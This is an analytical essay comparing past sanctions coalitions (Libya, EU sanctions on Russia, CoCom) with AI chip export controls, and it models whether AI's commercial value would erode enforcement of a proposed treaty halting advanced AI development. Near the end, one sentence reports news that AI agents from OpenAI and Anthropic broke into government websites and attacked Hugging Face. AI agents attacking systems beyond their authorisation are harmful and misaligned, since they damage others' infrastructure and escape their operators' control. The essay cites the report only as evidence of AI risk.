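The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in March 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men suspected of the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. France also wanted Libya's help investigating the 1989 bombing of a French airliner over Niger, which killed 171. The Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country, and in 1993 it also froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of certain oil equipment.

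The sanctions did not restrict Libya's oil exports. Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, attributes this to European dependence on Libyan oil, since Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya. The sanctions therefore cost most enforcing states little, and in the early years even Egypt and Iran largely respected them.

The Council reviewed the sanctions every four months, and Libya used each review to argue its case. It submitted reports on the damage the sanctions had done and lists of governments and organisations that had criticised them. It also publicised other countries' breaches while hiding its own smuggling. The United States chose not to pursue some breaches because a dispute might have won Libya more support.

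United Nations records show that in March 1998 the Arab League proposed three ways to try the suspects outside Britain and the United States, including a trial in a neutral country. In June the Organization of African Unity (OAU) added a deadline. Libya's UN ambassador sent the Council the text in *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Dorda, 1998). OAU members would immediately ignore the sanctions for religious travel, humanitarian emergencies and the organisation's own business. They would ignore all the sanctions from September unless the United States and Britain agreed by July to a trial in a neutral country.

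A British minister told Parliament that Britain, France and the United States had urged OAU members to fulfil their obligations under the UN Charter (Hansard, 1998). On 24 August 1998, Britain and the United States offered to try the suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law, with three Scottish judges and no jury. The Council unanimously endorsed the offer three days later in resolution 1192 (United Nations, *Security Council Welcomes Joint United Kingdom/United States Initiative*, 1998). The sanctions would stop as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French investigators. He reported this on 5 April 1999, and the sanctions stopped immediately (Federation of American Scientists, *UNSC officially acknowledges Libya's compliance*, 1999).

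The suspension needed no further vote, so no permanent member could block it. The Washington Institute adds that the word "suspension" was misleading, because only a new resolution could have brought the sanctions back. Libya could therefore count on relief, but Iraq could not, because resolution 1284 made Iraq's relief depend on repeated renewal.

Formally lifting the Libya sanctions took much longer. Libya had to meet further conditions, including showing that it had renounced terrorism. African leaders were still complaining about the delay in July 2002 (AfricanLII, *Decision on Lockerbie Case*), and the Council did not lift the sanctions until September 2003.

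Middle East Forum's *The Lockerbie Endgame* argues that sanctions needed "constant maintenance" and that Libya wore down the states enforcing them. Hurd argues that Britain and the United States gave up the sanctions because open defiance by so many governments would have damaged the Council's authority. Both accounts are consistent with the offer coming eleven weeks after the OAU's decision. Britain and the United States also seem to have conceded more than Libya, which in late 1992 had suggested a trial in a neutral country. But Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, had disowned an earlier proposal to hand the men over, so Libya might not have done so even if an agreement had been reached in 1993.

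The African governments threatened to leave but named a condition for staying, which Russia did not do when it broke with the North Korea sanctions. The United States and Britain could meet that condition and still get their main demand, a trial of the two suspects.

### How the European Union keeps renewing its Russia sanctions

The European Union introduced economic sanctions on Russia in 2014 and greatly expanded them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The measures now include a ban on seaborne Russian crude oil. Unlike the UN sanctions on Iraq and North Korea, they expire every six months unless all 27 governments agree to renew them. Any one government could therefore have ended them, but none did.

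Several governments demanded something in return for their consent. Pakhnyuk (2026) writes in *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions* that Hungary's former prime minister, Viktor Orbán, repeatedly threatened to block renewals to get concessions. In March 2026 Hungary and Slovakia held up the renewal of sanctions on individuals. The EU then dropped two living people from the list, one of them a Dutch oil trader, according to Liberal, a Greek news site. Orbán had just urged the EU to suspend its sanctions on Russian energy because the war in Iran had driven up prices.

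By June Orbán was out of office, and EU leaders for the first time renewed the economic sanctions for a full year. Sanctions on individuals ran into trouble again in September, when Slovakia rejected a one-year renewal and insisted on six months and the removal of several names, according to Censor.NET's *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026). France then unexpectedly asked for the removal of Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek billionaire. The listings were due to expire on 15 September, so governments extended them by a week to keep talking, according to TVN24's *Sankcje dla ludzi Kremla przedłużone o trzy lata* (2026).

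On 22 September they renewed the listings for three years and dropped Usmanov, another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, a former university rector and a company linked to Russia's shadow fleet. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the talks, calling this a "difficult compromise". The EU's main sanctions now run as follows:

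| Measures | Latest renewal | In force until |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions on trade, finance, energy and technology | 12 months, previously 6 | 31 July 2027 |
| Asset freezes and travel bans on more than 3,000 people and organisations over Ukraine | 36 months, previously 6 | 22 September 2029 |
| The same measures on 80 people and 20 organisations over hybrid attacks in Europe | 12 months | 9 October 2027 |

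The Brussels Times' *EU extends Russian sanctions until 2027, cementing stance on Ukraine invasion* (2026) gives the first date, and Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, gives the last. Longer terms reduce the chances to use the veto but do not abolish it. Under the old rule, the individual listings would have come up for renewal six times in three years.

Abstention helped too, because under EU treaty rules it does not prevent a unanimous decision. Latvia opposed removing the two billionaires but abstained to save the rest of the list, while planning its own sanctions on both men. Its prime minister called it a choice "between a bad and a much worse one", according to Babel's *EU to extend personal sanctions against Russia for three years* (2026). Sources differ on who else abstained. Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) names Estonia and reports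 that all three Baltic states relisted the men nationally, while The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) quotes a diplomat who named Belgium.

In December 2025, EU governments bypassed the veto to keep about €210 billion of Russia's central-bank assets frozen indefinitely. They used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a clause for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia could not block the decision.

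### Shared threat, renewal and a way out

A shared threat probably explains much of the difference between the EU and the three UN coalitions. Russia is still fighting a war next to the EU, whereas Iraq had left Kuwait by 1991 and many governments later thought it nearly disarmed. Most African governments had little to fear from Libya, so they had little reason to keep accepting even modest losses. But EU governments do not all feel equally threatened, as the disagreement between Latvia and Slovakia shows. Belonging to a union also lets them trade favours on many other matters much more easily than the members of a UN coalition can.

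Frequent renewal made both coalitions easier to pressure. Libya used the reviews to embarrass the enforcing states, and Hungary, Slovakia and France used the deadlines to bargain. In the EU, renewal also made every government take responsibility for the sanctions again, and the list kept growing. The governments seem to have valued this renewed commitment less than relief from the bargaining, since they chose longer terms as soon as they could agree on them.

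A coalition can hold together without offering its target a clear way out, at least for a few years. The EU's coalition against Russia has lasted, although the EU has set no conditions as precise as the ones Libya faced. Libya's clear condition let the enforcing states get the suspects to court before African governments abandoned the sanctions entirely. It worked partly because handing over two men did not threaten Qaddafi's hold on power, and few disarmament demands are that easy for a government to meet.

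## How the coalition that controls AI chips has held up

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The closest existing arrangement is a set of export controls that the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and a few other governments use to try to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. They want to stay ahead of China in military and commercial technology, and China has not broken any agreement by seeking the chips. Under an AI treaty, these governments would also have to restrain their own companies, and would lose the advantage over China that now motivates them to enforce the controls. The chip controls are therefore only partial evidence of how a treaty would fare, but they do show how governments act when the restricted goods are used for AI.

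### A supply chain with few suppliers

Developers train and run advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. This memory is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

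The United States can restrict much of this trade even when it takes place abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC depends on American equipment and design software, so Nvidia needs an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. A Chinese developer that wants chips as good as Nvidia's newest has almost no other supplier, whereas an Iranian firm looking for a machine tool can usually find another.

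Chips are much harder to control once they have left the factory. A server with eight Nvidia chips fits in a crate, and any reseller can send it on. A handful of companies and governments can limit what China manufactures, but limiting what it buys requires careful customs officers in every country where Nvidia has customers.

### What CoCom's members agreed on

Before the controls on AI chips, Western governments ran a technology embargo against the Soviet bloc for 44 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in March 1994. By the end its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They had no treaty, and each government used its own law to enforce common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses.

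CoCom decided by consensus. A government needed every other member's approval before it could let a company sell a listed item, so the United States could block a sale that all the others were willing to approve. The rule also protected the other members, because the United States could not add an item to the lists without their agreement.

CoCom members sometimes abandoned agreed controls. The committee restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain announced that it would stop applying the extra restrictions. Most other members soon did the same, which reduced controls on China to the Soviet level, but the committee continued to operate.

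In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the United States tried to go further than its partners had agreed. President Reagan had already banned American companies from selling equipment for a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. In June he extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, which regarded the pipeline as ordinary trade, told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

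The Toshiba–Kongsberg case broke rules that every CoCom member had accepted. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sent the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for ship propellers, with computer controls from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state company. The export papers described simpler machines. American officials said the equipment helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japan did not prosecute until 1987, after heavy American pressure. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more export inspectors.

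In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno explains CoCom's survival mainly by its members' shared aim of denying the Soviet Union military technology. Most did not want to damage the Soviet economy in general. CoCom worked best when its lists focused on goods with clear military value and the United States followed its own standards. In the 1970s, when the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, its partners took the controls less seriously.

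The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, lets each member decide on its own exports, and Russia is a member. So when the United States wanted to restrict AI chips in 2022, it had no committee to work through.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

The US Commerce Department announced its main chip controls on 7 October 2022, without waiting for its allies. It required licences to export AI chips above a set performance level to China, along with equipment for advanced chip factories. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. When the department tightened the limit in October 2023 to cover those chips, Nvidia designed another, the H20, to stay below the new limit.

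The equipment rules needed partners, because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought Dutch and Japanese machines. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, followed in September by requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light. Those machines can also make fairly advanced chips if the printing steps are repeated enough times, but more slowly and with more waste.

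Washington also wanted its partners to extend their controls to older models and to stop companies from servicing machines already in China, which lose precision without regular maintenance. The Netherlands took over the licensing of two older ASML models in September 2024, but neither partner imposed a general ban on servicing that year. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, and so avoided a repeat of the pipeline dispute.

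Money probably explains much of the Dutch caution. ASML, the largest Dutch technology company, increased its sales to China from €2.9 billion in 2022 (14 percent of its revenue) to €10.2 billion in 2024 (36 percent), according to its annual reports. Chinese factories were buying the machines they could still get, partly because they feared tighter rules. The Netherlands joined the coalition while these sales were growing, so its willingness to restrict EUV machines is weak evidence of how it would respond to a ban that cost ASML the rest of its Chinese business.

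In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months.

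### Licences for a share of the revenue

By then the United States was changing its mind repeatedly about sales to China itself:

| Date | American decision | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops H20 sales by requiring a licence | Resellers bring in over $1 billion of smuggled chips by July |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, for 15% of the revenue | The government restricts H20 imports |
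| November 2025 | Refuses to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer chip | The government bars foreign chips from new state-funded data centres |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows H200 sales case by case, for a 25% share | Officials tell some companies to buy only in special circumstances |
| May 2026 | Has cleared ten Chinese buyers | The buyers hold back on government advice |
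| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | The government threatens countermeasures |

The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), whereas Nvidia had weakened the H20 specifically to meet the export limit. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the H200 licences: sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and American buyers had to have enough supply.

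The US government collected its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Chinese officials reportedly feared that somebody might tamper with them there, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). They also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The targets of the UN campaigns tried to obtain what the coalition withheld, but China was turning away chips that the United States, the coalition's leading enforcer, had offered it.

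Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that sales make China dependent on American technology and that bans push Chinese companies to develop their own. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who thinks the right strategy is not to sell. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But China's government kept promoting domestic chips when American ones were on offer, so sales on these terms did not create much dependence.

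### How many H200s arrived

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

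Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

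These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price implied by smuggling cases for the similar H100, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Hardly any had arrived by mid-July. Either the figure for chips in Hong Kong is much too high or most of those chips are missing from Nvidia's sales figure. Either way, only a small part of the chips the United States had licensed reached the mainland.

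### What Nvidia stands to lose

In 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was $115.8 billion, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of that, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At that rate, capturing the whole $50 billion would add only about 11 percent to Nvidia's annual revenue.

Estimates of the loss from the November rule differ even more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Her claim is plausible while chips are scarce. If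 supply caught up with demand, each chip Nvidia could not sell to a Chinese customer would be a lost sale.

### Estimating smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Nobody has counted the chips, so the researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies, order large batches directly from server makers and send part of them on to China. The researchers set a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with random values from those ranges. The estimate's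 range is so wide because it is extrapolated from known cases.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, extended this work to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The estimate combines two others. One starts from alleged diversions outside China and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each probably sells. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close.

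The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate is about that wide. Two unproven cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions.

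The larger of the two is the American case against employees of Supermicro, a server maker. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, and it is unclear whether the missing 50,000 are in China.

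Other prosecutions are smaller. The parties to a plea deal in the Hao Global case accepted that about 1,800 H100s had reached China. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. That case matters for the coalition because a partner is prosecuting part of a trade that passes through its own port.

Inspectors have had trouble keeping up with smugglers. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen cites a news investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls is $55 million. Selling the chips within China is legal, so the buyers run little risk.

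By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and their total computing power tripled because more of them were newer models. The H20 ban gave buyers more reason to smuggle, and American prosecutors later brought their biggest case over shipments from this period, so the increase does not simply reflect weaker enforcement.

### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

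Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. American rules stopped them from buying the best chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on those chips in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The smuggling estimates do not include this trade.

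The United States closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS maintains that such services were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster's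 lawyers consider that position open to challenge.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. Agencies rarely admit this about their own rules, and the admission suggests a serious dispute within the administration. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people familiar with the matter who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster.

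A scandal at Nvidia may have affected the timing. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of several affairs, one of them with a former Megaspeed executive who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He has said he did not believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that he told House members in December that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, which he had earlier denied. At a Senate hearing two days later, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both demanded stricter enforcement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

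Enforcement may loosen again. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. That week he suggested in an interview that in two or three years Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China could also retaliate against enforcement by restricting mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the controls would tighten if the government confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

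### Did the United States give way first?

One reading is that the United States, the coalition's leader, gave in to commercial pressure before its partners did. It had restricted these chips on security grounds, then, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, licensed them in return for a share of the revenue. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. The scale of the licences also supports this reading. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Engadget reports a limit of 75,000 chips for each of the ten approved buyers, or 750,000 in all. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so full use of the licences would have increased that stock by more than a third.

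The other reading is that the United States adjusted a control that still restricts the most important technology. It never licensed Blackwell chips for China, and it turned down even the weaker B30A. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the controls on chip-making equipment were crucial, and in November the administration restricted remote access. CoCom also granted exceptions and shortened its lists without collapsing.

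The first reading fits the H200 decision better. The small number of deliveries doesn't count against it, because China's government held back most of the chips. The second reading fits the treatment of newer chips and equipment. The licences also showed that the arrangement does little to bind the United States, which leads it. In January 2026 the United States could approve the sales without a vote from the Dutch and Japanese officials who had asked their own companies to give up sales. Under CoCom's rules, it would have needed every other member's consent for sales like these.

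Trump's suggestion about Blackwell would turn the control into a delay, because each generation of chips would go on sale once a better one was available. A delay of two or three years may be enough for governments that want to stay ahead of China, but it would not be enough for a treaty that capped the total computing power available for AI, since a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

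## Would AI's commercial value speed or slow enforcement fatigue?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that would go much further than the chip controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable AI. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt on development might last decades.

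A state that enforced UN sanctions gave up trade with one country. A state that enforced this draft would also give up the better models its own companies could have built, so the commercial value of AI would add directly to c, the yearly cost of enforcement.

### Who breaks the agreement

Iraq, Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the main states enforcing sanctions on them. The closest AI equivalent is a small or medium-sized country that trains a forbidden model on imported chips. If the enforcing states cut that country off, they would lose their AI sales there but keep whatever AI business the treaty allowed elsewhere.

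The three campaigns are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China broke the treaty. Russia broke the embargo on North Korean arms, and the Security Council could do nothing because Russia has a veto. The EU's sanctions on Russia show that a coalition can hold together for years against a great power, but those sanctions required governments to give up trade with Russia. States enforcing an AI treaty would have to go without better AI while their strongest rival built it. Most would probably drop the limits within months, before fatigue could set in.

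A company might also break the limits while its government tolerated it, as the Emirates long did with Dubai's merchants. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, which would be the treaty's main enforcers, so if either government tolerated violations, enforcement would already be eroding. Other states could penalise the company directly, as Congress did with Toshiba Machine. A developer that rents foreign data centres and sells abroad would have a lot to lose, like Total in Iran, but one that uses Chinese chips and sells only in China would be closer to the teapot refineries, which American sanctions hardly affected.

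### More money than Iraq or Iran could offer

Iraq could tempt foreign governments to break sanctions only by offering its own oil and contracts. If a coalition restricted AI, any enforcing state could gain by leaving, whoever the violator was, because it could then build better AI itself.

The sums involved in AI are already larger than those in any of the sanctions campaigns. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil during the entire oil-for-food programme. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, says Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, more than twice what Iran earned from crude oil and condensate in all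 of 2025.

These figures overstate what enforcing states would give up, since companies could keep selling their existing models. But investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion largely because they expect much better models, which the treaty would forbid.

Slowing down may cost AI developers less than it seems. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 16 percent that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown helps developers financially because each new model costs far more than the last. The rise is weak evidence for this, because a stockbroker also began recommending the shares that day. Six weeks is also far shorter than a ban lasting decades, and UA.News describes a longer delay as the main risk for investors.

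Nvidia has a clearer interest in opposing a halt, because fewer new models mean fewer chip orders. Jensen Huang rejects the case for slowing down, and the H200 licences followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. Some firms lobby for restrictions instead. In October a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised changes to the bill. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

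The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important, and AI is now very prominent. This is a good answer for the period when a legislature is voting on a treaty, but less convincing for the years afterwards. Lobbying would probably do more damage then, because enforcement would depend on export licences, inspections and prosecutions that few voters follow.

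### Who goes without, and for how long

President Xi has warned that unequal access to technology could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that current AI development may exclude billions of people from its benefits. If a treaty denied chips to some countries, they could direct this complaint at the states enforcing it. If a hospital in a country outside the treaty could not run software that detects cancer, that country's government would blame the enforcing states, as Iraq's did for the deaths of its children.

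The MIRI draft would avoid much of this harm. Countries in the treaty could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. But the exemptions for medicine in the Iran sanctions did not make banks handle Iranian payments, and a cloud company might likewise turn away a medical customer that the treaty permits, to avoid the cost of checking it.

Exemptions also cannot answer complaints about treatments that more capable AI might have discovered. Campaigners could estimate how many deaths those treatments would have prevented, but nobody could check the estimate with a later survey, the way demographers checked the estimates for Iraq. This is a prediction, since no treaty has yet denied anyone AI.

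Better training methods would make the limits less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds a year. A developer secretly training a model on 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations if each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If methods improved at the estimated rate, a developer starting three years later would need one twenty-seventh as many operations for the same capability, and could finish in just over two months.

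Open models add to the problem because anyone can download and run them, and a government cannot recall copies that people already have. Enforcing states might then tire for a different reason. They would be getting less security for the same costs.

The draft addresses this by banning research into better training methods and more efficient chips. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The ban would probably slow progress considerably, because much of that progress depends on large experiments. But it would be harder to enforce than a ban on machine tools, because researchers can email a new training method across a border.

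### What could keep governments enforcing

A country that builds AI it cannot control endangers itself along with everyone else, whereas a country that kept trading with Iraq did not make an Iraqi attack on itself more likely. In the repeated game, the expected harm from a country's own AI works like p, the yearly penalty for defecting, and no other government has to impose it. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI coalition to last longer than the UN ones.

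It works only if governments believe in the danger. Even those that do may leave the coalition if they think their own engineers are more careful than everyone else's. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then, UA.News has reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into American and Australian government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yet in November President Trump still called the technology "almost completely good".

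Rivalry could also help sustain enforcement. Russia gained little from a weaker North Korea, but the United States and China would each gain a lot if the other stopped developing better AI, so each would have a selfish reason to watch the other closely. But the country in the lead would give up more by stopping. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government might see a halt as giving up that lead, and a Chinese government might see it as a chance to catch up in secret.

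An AI treaty would also need fewer suppliers to cooperate than an oil embargo does, because only a handful of companies make the best chips and the machines used to produce them. That makes enforcement easier while they all cooperate, but one defection can do great damage. The United States alone decided to sell H200 chips to China. Inspectors would also have to find the chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

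A campaign against one violator might also end before anyone tired of it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, countries quickly contributed money and troops, and most of their quarrels came later. Cutting off a data centre could take only weeks, while the embargo on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years. But sanctions usually work slowly. Libya took seven years to hand over two suspects, and an AI developer could train many models in that time. Even after a quick success against one violator, governments would still have to pay to monitor everyone else under the treaty. MIRI's researchers think even a five-year halt might be too short.

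### The repeated game with AI's numbers

A government keeps enforcing as long as c ≤ δs + p, where c is the commercial value it gives up, s is the yearly security benefit, and δ is the weight it puts on next year compared with this year. Suppose s = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0, and c starts at 4 in year 0 and doubles every year. Then c is 8 in year 1, still below the limit of 9, and 16 in year 2, when enforcement fails. If s also doubles every year, the limit rises from 9 to 18 and then 36, and c stays below it.

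| Change to the basic case | First year enforcement fails |
|---|---|
| None (perceived danger stays fixed) | 2 |
| Danger grows by 50 percent a year | 3 |
| Danger doubles every year | Never |
| Danger doubles, but governments learn of each rise a year late | Never |
| Danger doubles, but governments learn of each rise two years late | 2 |
| Cost starts at 1, as it might with a small violator | 4 |
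| Defectors pay a fixed penalty of 8 a year | 3 |
| Defectors lose 90 percent of what they gain | 5 |

The yearly doubling is an assumption, not a forecast. The game also measures money and safety on the same scale and assumes that the coalition collapses a year after any member leaves. Governments in the game do not foresee the doubling. If they did, the coalition could collapse sooner.

The exact years therefore mean little, but the differences between the rows are useful. When the cost doubles every year, cutting the initial cost by three-quarters extends enforcement by only two years. The fixed penalty extends it by only one, even though the penalty is almost as large as the original security benefit. Enforcement lasts indefinitely only in the rows where governments see the danger rise as fast as the value of AI, with at most a year's delay.

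Governments in late 2026 seem closer to the basic case. Company accounts show AI's commercial value clearly, while the evidence of danger comes from incidents, some of which companies disclose weeks later. AI's commercial value would therefore probably speed up fatigue in any treaty that limited American and Chinese developers. The enforcing states would lose much less by acting against a small violator, and their shared fear of its system could well hold the coalition together longer than the one against Iraq. A serious accident could quickly change how governments weigh commercial value against danger, but only if it happened while the coalition was still intact.

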